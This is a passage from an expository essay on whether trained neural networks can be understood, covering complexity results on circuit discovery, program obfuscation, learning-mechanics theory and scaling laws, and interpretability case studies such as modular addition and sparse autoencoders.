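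*Given a network, one input and a number u, is there a set of at most u units that produces the same output on that input without the rest of the network?*

They proved that the circuit problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, in the same sense. If P and NP are different, no method can quickly solve every case of the circuit problem. Most computer scientists believe they are different, but the question was still open in early December 2026.

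One of their proofs takes the NP-hard problem of determining whether a crowd contains k people who are all friends with one another and turns it into a network. The network has one input unit, one unit for each person, one for each friendship, and one output unit. The input unit switches on every person's unit. A friendship unit switches on only if both friends' units are on. The output unit switches on if the number of friendship units that are on is at least k(k − 1)/2, the number of pairs in a group of k.

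For k = 4, the output needs six friendships. Four mutual friends have exactly six, so they give a circuit of 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 units. If the crowd contains no such group, any six friendships involve at least five people, and the smallest circuit has at least 13 units. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit would therefore also find groups of mutual friends quickly. Checking every group is impractical because a crowd of 1,000 people contains about 3 × 10⁴¹ groups of 20.

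This network has only four layers, so keeping networks shallow does not remove the difficulty. Adolfi and colleagues make a second standard assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], under which the problem remains hard even if the circuit is small and the network has few inputs and small weights.

Accepting a slightly oversized circuit doesn't make the search easy either. Suppose a fast method always found a circuit within ten units of the smallest. Someone could join eleven copies of a network together and apply the method to the whole. With at most ten surplus units among eleven copies, at least one copy would have none, so the method would have found the smallest circuit there. The proofs also rule out fast methods that come arbitrarily close to the smallest size in percentage terms, but they don't rule out a fast method that always finds a circuit within a fixed multiple of the smallest size, for example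 twice as big.

A circuit that works for one input may fail for others. Checking a proposed circuit on one input takes a single run, but checking it on every possible input requires an enormous search. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that finding a small circuit for all inputs is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe contains harder problems than NP. They think this partly explains why some circuits match a network on test data and then fail elsewhere.

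Adolfi and colleagues also found that it is easier to find a circuit that gives the right output and contains at least one unit whose removal would change that output. One way is to remove units one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. This is fast, but the circuit may still contain many useless units. If the first unit removed is the output unit, the "circuit" is the entire network. The search can favour smaller circuits. Adolfi and colleagues suspect that a popular automatic method, which also removes one component at a time, gets interesting results because it solves this easier problem.

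NP-hardness only describes the worst cases, though. The friendship network came from a proof, not from training. Satisfiability is the best-known NP-complete problem, yet engineers regularly solve cases with millions of variables, because practical cases usually have structure that the hardest ones lack. People also don't need the smallest possible circuit, since one with a few extra units may be just as easy to follow.

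Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far is against it. Current methods often give conflicting results and find circuits that do not reproduce the network's behaviour. That evidence is ambiguous, because weak methods would produce the same failures, as they did with the 6502 processor.

A similar dispute concerns a claimed proof that no practical method can learn human-like intelligence from data. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) objects that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. It adds that any repaired version would have to account for the kinds of solution a particular learning system tends to find. Likewise, a proof that trained networks are hard to interpret would have to apply to the networks that training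 actually produces.

If such a proof existed, it would still concern practical opacity, because there would be circuits to find. But no realistic amount of computation could search 10⁴¹ possibilities, so practical opacity can be permanent.

### Programs made unintelligible on purpose

Some programs are deliberately made hard to understand. An *obfuscator* rewrites a program so that it still gives the same outputs but its code reveals as little as possible. A company could use one to sell a program without revealing its method. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) remark in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs", but they wanted to know whether anyone could guarantee it.

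The ideal is a "virtual black box". Anything that people could work out in reasonable time from the rewritten code, they could also work out by just running the program on inputs of their choice. Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. Lecture slides from UIC, the University of Illinois Chicago, give a compact counterexample with three secret numbers, α, β and γ:

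| Input x | Output P(x) |
|---|---|
| x is α | β |
| x is a program that outputs β when given α | γ |
| anything else | no answer |

A person who can only run P has almost no chance of learning γ, because this requires guessing α or β. If each secret has 128 bits, a guess has about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of being right. But a person who has P's code, however scrambled, can give it to P as input, and P will output γ because that code outputs β when given α.

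Barak and colleagues admit that their counterexamples are contrived. They stress that their result does not rule out other ways of making programs unintelligible, and they propose some weaker standards.

One of these, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, applies to any two programs that have the same size and give the same output for every input. After obfuscation, nobody can tell in reasonable time which of the two programs the obfuscated code came from. For example, if someone obfuscated the tidy and untidy networks that compute exclusive or, the results would not reveal which weights the original had. Such an obfuscator hides at least as much as any other rewriting of about the same size could.

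*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to build an indistinguishability obfuscator. The construction is secure if four long-studied problems are as hard as they seem. Earlier constructions relied on assumptions made up for the purpose, and cryptographers broke several of them.

An obfuscated program can have a simple explanation that nobody except its author can find, even with access to all the code. Training is not designed to hide anything, so such programs are not evidence that trained networks are equally hard to decipher.

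### Yampolskiy's dilemma

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) combines several of these ideas to argue that, for certain decisions by advanced AI, no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible to people. A simplified explanation leaves out factors that contributed to the decision, while a complete one is a copy of the model.

He gives the example of a system that judges mortgage applications from a hundred facts about the applicant. He argues that an explanation mentioning only the one or two most important facts is inaccurate because the others contributed too. This doesn't follow. Suppose the system adds up a score for each fact and approves any application with a total above zero. An applicant's income adds 5, her savings add 3, and each of the other 98 facts can subtract at most 0.05. Those 98 facts can subtract no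 more than 4.9 altogether, so the system will approve her whatever they are, and her income and savings fully explain the approval. If each of the other facts could subtract 0.1, together they could outweigh her income and savings, and the short explanation might not be enough.

Adolfi and colleagues use the term *sufficient reason* for a set of facts that determines the output in this way. They proved that finding the smallest one is NP-hard, even for networks with a single hidden layer. A decision may therefore have a simple, accurate explanation that is hard to find, a possibility that Yampolskiy's dilemma omits.

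He argues more generally that an explanation must be shorter than the model without losing relevant information, and that some data cannot be compressed without loss. The counting argument proves that incompressible strings exist, but not that the decisions of AI systems are among them. Tilman Räuker and colleagues, whom Adolfi and colleagues quote, report that researchers can often remove much of a network with little or no loss in performance. At least some of the information in such a network is therefore irrelevant to what it does.

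Yampolskiy also expects any concept that would require an IQ score above 250 to be out of people's reach, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against each other and do not measure the difficulty of ideas. People can also understand more with notation, diagrams and computers than they can in their heads.

His argument about length is stronger. A chess program could justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves, but other justifications may be too long for anyone to grasp. The 549-move chess ending already supports this point.

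However, a claim about "certain decisions" could be true of a system whose other decisions are all easy to explain. The demand for 100% accuracy is also stricter than the standard people apply to other explanations, since even the gas laws are only approximate. Yampolskiy has a reasonable case that large networks are intrinsically unintelligible to humans if an explanation must cover every decision without error. If some error is acceptable, whether they are unintelligible depends on how regular trained networks are, which researchers have to measure.

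## Laws of training and the comparison with turbulence

Networks behave quite regularly during training, at least on average. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that these regularities will develop into a theory called *learning mechanics*, which would predict how a network trains and performs from its design and data. They write that the obstacle is "not opacity, but complexity", where opacity means hidden rules. Training has no hidden rules, but neither does turbulence, and parts of turbulence still seem to be beyond anyone's understanding.

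Simon and colleagues use fluid flow to show how a partial theory can be useful. Nobody can calculate every eddy in a pipe, but engineers can use the Reynolds number to predict whether the flow will be turbulent and how a wider pipe would affect it. Simon and colleagues think similar knowledge of neural networks is accumulating in five areas: solvable cases, mathematical limits, empirical laws, training settings, and behaviour shared across networks.

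### A network with an exact solution

Removing the non-linear function from every unit leaves a *deep linear network*. However many layers it has, it can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so it cannot learn the exclusive-or function. Its training is still non-linear because the output depends on products of weights in different layers.

The smallest example has one weight in each of two layers, a and b, so an input x produces the output abx. Suppose the right output is sx. If the steps are small, gradient descent follows these equations:

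da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

If the two weights start out equal, their product u = ab follows an S-shaped curve from its starting value u₀ up to s:

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) × e^(−2st))

Learning is slow at first because each weight's rate of change is proportional to the other weight, and both are tiny. It speeds up as they grow, which happens sooner when s is large. Starting from u₀ = 0.001, a network learns half of a pattern of strength 3 by time 1.33, and half of a pattern of strength 1 by time 3.45. When the strong pattern is half learned, the weak one has reached only 1.4% of its final value. A network with a single layer would learn both at the same pace.

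In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that larger linear networks split into independent patterns of this kind if the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights suit the task. The linear case suggests why ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

### Infinitely wide networks

Physicists derive the gas laws by treating a gas as if it had infinitely many molecules, and theorists similarly treat a network's *width*, the number of units in each hidden layer, as infinite. The result depends on how they scale the network's output as the width grows.

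Suppose n hidden units contribute to a network's output, and training has to change the output by 1. If the network divides the sum of their contributions by √n, each contribution has to change by only 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 units. As n grows, the weights and hidden activations hardly move, but their changes add up to a large change in the output. Theorists call such a network "lazy", and they can accurately predict its training and its average error on new examples. If the network divides by n instead, each contribution has to change by about 1, however large n is. The hidden units then adapt to the data, and theorists call the network "rich".

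Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment in which a "student" network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a "teacher" with three. When they multiply the student's output by 0.1, its weights grow and cluster around the teacher's three directions, so plotting them shows what the teacher does. When they multiply it by 30, the loss still falls, but the weights stay almost where they started. The scaling factor can therefore determine whether a network's weights reveal what it has learned.

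The lazy limit is easier to analyse, but it leaves out the changes inside the network that people most want to understand. Theorists have also studied the rich limit, but they have exact solutions only for special cases. Many of them believe that real networks roughly approximate infinite ones, much as a simulation on a grid approximates a continuous fluid. Nobody has proved this, and Simon and colleagues say it would be refuted by a benefit of finite size that a network could not get in any other way.

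### Scaling laws

The best-known regularity of large networks is that their loss falls along a smooth curve as they grow. For language models, the loss is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / T^0.28

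N is the number of weights and T the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 stands for the part of the text that no network could predict.

DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, which has 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for a network with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes roughly as much computation. DeepMind trained the smaller network, named it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on most tests. A loss of 1.94 means that the network typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%.

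The formula's constants are less certain than its prediction that Chinchilla would do better than Gopher. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data recovered from the original paper's charts and got 1.82 instead of 1.69 for the unpredictable part of the loss. Their version gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, which is still lower than Gopher's.

Kolmogorov derived the exponent −5/3 for turbulence from the units alone, but nobody can yet calculate 0.34 or 0.28 from a description of the network and its data. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher in the field, argues that a theory that predicted the exponent would probably have the right concepts, because this single number reflects the data, the architecture and the training method together. The post also mentions the idea that a smooth loss curve consists of many small jumps,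 each marking the learning of one ability. The linear network shows how that could happen, since thousands of S-shaped curves with different starting times would add up to a smooth one.

Theorists have had more success explaining a law about the *learning rate*, the number η that sets how far the weights move at each step. If the loss is pictured as a valley with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.01, a curvature of 190 gives −0.9, so the weights jump from side to side but close in on the bottom. A curvature of 210 gives −1.1, so each jump is bigger than the last. The jumps grow when the curvature is above 2/η, which is 200 here. When a typical network trains on all its data at every step, the largest curvature rises to about this limit and stays there, because the growing jumps push the weights towards a flatter part of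 the valley, which makes the jumps shrink again.

### Tuning a small network to train a large one

The learning rate is a *hyperparameter*, a setting that people choose before training starts. The best value for a small network is usually wrong for a wide one, and trying many values on a very large network would cost too much. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues showed how to scale the settings so that the best values for a small network also work for a large one.

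A unit might receive inputs from 256 others, each with an activation of about 1. Its starting weights are random, so the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of the width. Widening the layer sixteen times, to 4,096 units, quadruples the sum, so the starting weights should be a quarter as large to keep it the same size.

The weight changes in a training step add up instead of cancelling, because gradient descent moves all the weights in directions that push the sum the same way. Adam, a common training method for language models, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate. At a rate of 0.001, one step changes the sum by about 0.26 in the narrow layer and 4.1 in the wide one. To keep the two changes equal, the wide layer's learning rate should be a sixteenth as large, or 0.0000625. Other rules apply to the first and last layers.

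Yang's team tuned the training settings on a model with 40 million weights, then used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed a published model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model once.

Transferring settings from a narrow network to a wide one is the closest parallel to the Reynolds number, and to Froude's rules for testing model ships. But the wide network still learns more than the narrow one, whereas two flows with the same shape and Reynolds number are exact scaled copies of each other. The theory also applies strictly only at infinite width, and researchers can only partly explain why the best settings stabilise at the much smaller widths people use.

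### Do different networks learn the same thing?

A law of training is more useful if separately trained networks develop similar internal structure. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as networks improve, they converge on one shared model of reality, whether they learn from pictures or from text.

Their main test used 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they found the ten others that produced the most similar activations in a vision network. They did the same for the captions in a language model, then counted how many of the ten neighbours matched. Unrelated networks would share about 1% of their neighbours. The pairs they tested shared more, and better language models shared more with the vision networks.

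In 2026 researchers disagreed about what this test measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with a network's size even when there is no real similarity. Wide networks have more activations that can match by chance, and deep ones have more layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions and measured how high the scores went when nothing matched. The correction reduced the correlation between one measure of overall similarity and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close together, but not on the overall arrangement.

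Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argued in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. The ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, and in so small a collection a picture of a car may have any other car as a neighbour. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the nearest neighbour could be a car in the same pose for a vision network and a caption about the same make for a language model. The share of neighbours common to vision networks and language models fell from 13.5% to 0.8%, while pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the upward trend.

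The trend may depend on the captions. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) measured how language models' general knowledge correlated with their agreement with a vision network. The correlation was 0.46 with short, noisy captions from Wikipedia and 0.66 with careful descriptions. Skill at mathematics problems did not correlate significantly with agreement. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene, and that correcting for this changes their ranking. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) adds that the rival hypotheses rest on measures of different strength, applied under different conditions.

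These results are fairly consistent. Networks that learn from the same kind of data resemble each other closely, while vision and language networks share broad categories but not fine detail. The close resemblance makes it more likely that an explanation of one language model will help explain the next. But similar networks may still compute their answers differently, since two networks could place the same words close together for different reasons.

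### Where the comparison with turbulence holds

| | Turbulent fluid | Network in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The Navier-Stokes equations | The formula for updating weights, plus the data |
| Interacting parts | Eddies of many sizes | Up to billions of weights or more |
| Lawful averages | The energy spectrum | The loss |
| Guide to changes of size | Reynolds number | Rules for scaling hyperparameters |
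| Measurement | Limited and inexact | Every weight at every step |
| Repetition | Never exactly the same in an experiment | Exact, if the arithmetic runs in the same order |
| Traces of the past | Small eddies lose them | Weights keep them |

Networks also have a version of the closure problem. The rate at which a network's outputs change depends on how strongly a training step on one example affects its output for another. That influence also changes during training, at a rate that depends on a more complicated quantity, which itself changes, and so on. Jiaoyang Huang and Horng-Tzer Yau derived this endless chain of equations in 2019. In an infinitely wide lazy network, the influence stays constant and the chain stops at the first equation, so theorists can solve that case.

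Network researchers can measure and repeat everything, which gives them a great advantage over fluid experimenters, who can never restore every eddy to its starting position. A network researcher can change one training example, run the training again and see exactly what difference it makes, although for the largest networks this costs too much to do often.

The comparison with turbulence fails most seriously in how each system depends on its past. Kolmogorov's theory works because small eddies are unaffected by how the flow began. Training is meant to make a network's weights retain something of the data, so averaging over its weights or answers can hide what someone wants to know.

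Suppose a network has learned the safe dose of a drug wrongly. If this fact matters for one token in a million, and the network gives the right token a probability of 1% there instead of 90%, its loss rises by ln(90)/1,000,000, or about 0.0000045. No scaling law is accurate enough to reveal such a small change.

### Is opacity built into learning?

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the comparison with complex natural systems. Like Boge, they separate how a network learns from what it learns. They call a lack of understanding of how a network's weights develop during training *learning opacity*, and trace it to three properties that networks share with systems such as the weather and animal populations.

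The first is sensitivity to initial conditions. In a simple model of population growth, starting values of 0.51 and 0.52 lead to 0.53 and 0.996 after ten generations. For networks, Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which training succeeded with one method of choosing the random starting weights and failed with another. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment changed the typical size of all the weights rather than changing a few slightly. People can sometimes work out the right size in advance, as the rule for starting weights in wide layers shows.

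The second property is feedback. Every weight affects the gradient, which in turn changes every weight. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers have no usable formula for the weights of a realistic network and have to rely on experiments and statistics. But feedback alone doesn't rule out a formula. In the linear network, each weight's rate of change depends on the other, and the equations still have an exact solution.

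Their third property, dependence on context, has the best support. A network's context is its training data, and both the content and the order of the data matter. In one experiment they describe, an imperceptible change to a single training image reversed the network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity "may be irreducible", because removing these properties would change how networks learn. The properties will remain, but it doesn't follow that the opacity will. Turbulence has all three, and physicists can still explain how its energy spreads. Like the path of each eddy, the path of each weight through training probably can't be explained in a way people could grasp. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for the right coarse-grained description.

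### The sceptics' objections

Simon and colleagues reply to five objections to their programme. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. They answer that large networks are recent, that many more people now study them, and that other sciences also took decades. This is a fair reason to continue, but it doesn't show that the programme has succeeded. *Quick paper review*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that the field has mostly explained phenomena people already knew about, and that engineers get little from it apart from rules for scaling hyperparameters. It adds that even those rules can come from experiments or simple toy models. That is partly true, since the argument about cancelling terms fits in two paragraphs, but a good theory should provide short derivations.

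Another objection is that the systems that theorists can solve are far too simple to tell us about chatbots. Simon and colleagues accept that a full theory of chatbots is a long way off, and hope for "local theories" of particular parts. This reply is convincing because hyperparameter transfer shows that a local theory can work in a very large model.

Some sceptics say that a model's behaviour is what matters, and that equations for its weights are too fine-grained to capture it. Defenders of learning mechanics reply that networks need a physics, a biology and a psychology, with learning mechanics as the physics and mechanistic interpretability as the biology. This reply concedes the sceptics' point, because physics alone would not explain why a chatbot lied.

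The most serious objection is that the field needs a theory of data rather than a theory of learning. Simon and colleagues say it needs both, and list the structure of natural data among their open problems. Yet their exact solutions depend on drastically simplified data, such as uncorrelated inputs, and the exponents of scaling laws probably depend largely on the structure of text. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that much of what a network learns is separate facts about the world, a theory of data could describe how common different kinds of facts are but could not replace the facts.

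The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues thought it unlikely that AI working alone would suddenly solve the theory of deep learning. That reply looks weaker now that AI agents have settled the Navier-Stokes problem, although that problem had an exact statement and the theory of deep learning does not. They also replied that people who oversee AI need a theory they can follow themselves. This reply is stronger, because a theory that only machines could understand would leave networks as unintelligible to humans as before.

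### What such a theory could answer

| Question about a network | Could learning mechanics answer it? |
|---|---|
| How far will the loss fall if the network and its data double in size? | Yes, from measured laws |
| What learning rate suits a network sixteen times wider? | Yes, approximately |
| Which parts of a task will it learn first? | In solvable cases |
| Why does the loss fall at the rate it does? | Not yet |
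| When will it become able to write a proof? | Not yet, and perhaps not without a theory of data |
| How does this network add two numbers? | Not by itself |
| Does this network have a hidden fault? | No |

The "not yet" answers are the best candidates for practical opacity, because smooth, repeatable curves usually have a cause that people can state, and researchers can run as many small experiments as they can afford. Predicting a particular ability is harder, because a small drop in the average loss may include a large improvement on one rare kind of problem. Park (2026) notes in *Automation Without Understanding* that no systematic theory yet predicts which forms of reasoning will emerge at a given scale.

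The last two questions are about one particular set of weights. *Quick paper review* says there is "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network" through learning mechanics, let alone to audit one. Simon and colleagues largely agree that their theory would be too low-level to answer questions of meaning on its own. They hope instead that it could define exactly what a feature is and establish when to expect a network to divide into separate parts. An investigator would still have to examine the network itself to find those features and parts.

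## What reverse-engineering of trained networks has shown

To find out how a particular network adds two numbers, researchers have to reverse-engineer that network. They have done this most completely for small networks that do clock arithmetic, and much less so for the large language models behind chatbots.

### Addition by rotation

On a clock face the numbers start again after 12, so 9 + 5 = 2. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned to add modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, have attention layers, which move information between tokens, and ordinary layers, which process the information at each token. This one had a single layer of each kind, with 512 hidden units in the ordinary layer.

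The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised those but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%, a late improvement that researchers call *grokking*. The network could not have answered new sums from memory, so it must have learned a method for working them out.

Nanda and colleagues found that it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For a modulus P and a whole number k, the angle for the number a is wa, where w = 2πk/P. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles with the usual identities:

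cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. On a clock with k = 1, each hour is worth 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The cosine and sine of 270° are 0 and −1, and those of 150° are −0.87 and 0.5. The identities give:

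cosine of the sum = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sine of the sum = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These belong to an angle of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 each score 0.87, and 8, opposite it on the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle and k = 1, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network avoids this by using five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 14, neighbouring numbers are 45° apart, but numbers eight apart nearly coincide, because eight steps make 112/113 of a full turn. An answer that is wrong by eight therefore scores 0.998 at k = 14, but it scores −0.99 at k = 35. If all five values count equally, its total is 1.4, against 5 for the right answer.

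To test this account, the team used *ablation*, which means removing or replacing parts of a network and measuring the effect:

| Change to the network | Loss on the task |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas in sines and cosines | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove everything except the five values of k from the output scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten combinations of activations that carry the five cosines and sines | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
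| Remove those ten combinations | 5.27 |

Without the ten combinations, the network did worse than random guessing, which would give a loss of ln(113), or about 4.73. Removing parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant made the network slightly better.

The explanation also accounted for the sudden improvement during training. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five values of k and saw the rotation method develop gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new sums hardly changed. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as a training rule that favours small weights removed the memorised answers.

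This network was opaque in practice until someone explained it. The explanation took a great deal of manual effort and was incomplete. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Nanda's team showed what goes into the ordinary layer and what comes out, but not how its units turn one into the other.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Similar networks can learn different methods for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. One with normal attention placed the numbers on a circle and added their angles, a method they call the Clock. Another, whose attention always gave both numbers equal weight, used a method they call the Pizza, which also places the numbers on a circle but then finds the midpoint between the two points.

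On the clock face, the midpoint between 9 (at 270°) and 5 (at 150°) lies in the direction of 210°. Doubling that gives 420°, which is 60° after a full turn, so the answer is again 2. Every other pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. For example, 1 + 1 gives a midpoint at 30°, which also doubles to 60°. Midpoints for different sums fall into different slices of the circle, hence the name.

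The method fails for numbers on opposite sides, such as 9 and 3, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. The Pizza's score for an answer c reflects this weakness:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The Clock's score has no such factor, so researchers can tell the methods apart by checking whether the score of the right answer depends on the difference between a and b. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the second network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for only 75%. The network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three, because each circle fails on different pairs.

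Yip and colleagues then worked out how the ordinary layer of a Pizza network doubles the angle. Each hidden unit responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction φ, and raises the scores of answers near the angle 2φ. If the midpoint lies in direction m and a candidate answer is at angle γ, the combined effect of many evenly spaced units is close to an integral over the whole circle:

∫ max(0, cos(m − φ)) × cos(2φ − γ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2m − γ)

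This is largest when γ is twice m. Each unit contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve, as when estimating an integral by hand. The same explanation fitted 150 other networks.

Some networks that Zhong and colleagues trained ran the Clock and Pizza algorithms in parallel, and others used methods without circles. This variety could be a problem for interpretability. Sawant and Krejčí write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) that if similar networks did not form similar circuits, attempts to understand language models would be "practically doomed to failure".

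*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract method. A hidden unit that works at k = 14 responds almost equally to numbers eight apart, so it narrows the answer to a scattered group of candidates. Units at other values of k pick out other groups, and the right answer is the one number that belongs to every group. The Chinese remainder theorem works similarly: the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of values of k a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they confirmed this in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention.

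Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on the level of description. Even if every network had its own method, explaining them all would take more work but would still be possible, since the Clock and Pizza algorithms are both easy to follow. So far, the evidence from modular addition favours practical opacity over intrinsic unintelligibility.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

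Someone who understands a network should need less work to prove that it performs well. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to measure understanding in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give larger numbers more attention and copy the number that gets the most. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number gets by about 3.4, so if the inputs are 3, 12, 40 and 41, the 41 gets about 77% of the attention and the 40 gets nearly all the rest.

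Without any understanding, a proof of a network's accuracy has to run all 16.8 million possible inputs. Gross and colleagues used their explanation to write shorter proofs:

| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the network's answers to every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| The network's division into separate parts | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| An account of what the parts do | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |

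Knowing how the network divides into parts made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The shortest proof in the table was another 16 times shorter but lowered the guarantee by 25 points. The networks' actual accuracy was 99.9% throughout. The guarantee drops because a proof must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does the most harm possible. Proofs of the same kind gave better guarantees for networks that fitted the simplified account more closely.

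This measure reflects both how accurate an explanation is and how easy it is to understand. A proof that checks every input is as accurate as possible but no easier to understand than a giant table, while a very short proof may guarantee almost nothing. The measure also reveals when an explanation only sounds good, because a false account of a network's parts won't support a strong guarantee.

Gross and colleagues ran into one obstacle that may be permanent. Small deviations from the simple explanation of how a network works occur throughout it and usually don't build up, but the team could not prove this without multiplying everything out. They speculate that in many cases there is no short reason for this that a person could understand. If they are right, some networks are intrinsically unintelligible to people who want a worst-case guarantee. That is a demanding standard, however, and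 a person can understand how a network finds the largest of four numbers without knowing why its small errors stay small.

### Many features in one neuron

Researchers have found that a single hidden unit, or neuron, in a language model responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called *superposition*, is that a model represents more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over many neurons.

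Two activations are enough to carry three features. Let feature A be an arrow of length 1 pointing at 0°, B an arrow at 120° and C an arrow at 240°. The horizontal and vertical parts of each arrow are the two activations:

| Feature | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later unit can detect A by measuring how far the combined arrow points towards 0°. If only A is present, the result is 1. If only B or only C is present, the result is −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero, so there is no false alarm. But if A and B occur together, the detectors for A and B each get only 0.5. Superposition therefore works well when features are rare and seldom coincide, as is the case for most topics in a text. An investigator who looks only at the first activation sees a number that changes with all three features.

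A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network meant to undo this. It is trained to reproduce a language model's activations after passing them through a very wide layer in which only a few units may be active at a time. Ideally, each unit in that layer corresponds to one feature. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, and test the label by switching the feature on or off in the original model.

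In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The largest had room for 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the team held that feature at a high value, the model described itself as the bridge.

The autoencoder missed many of the concepts Claude 3 Sonnet had learned. The model could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. They estimated that an autoencoder would need roughly a billion features to find a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. In the same year, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced some of those activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's predictions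 became only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

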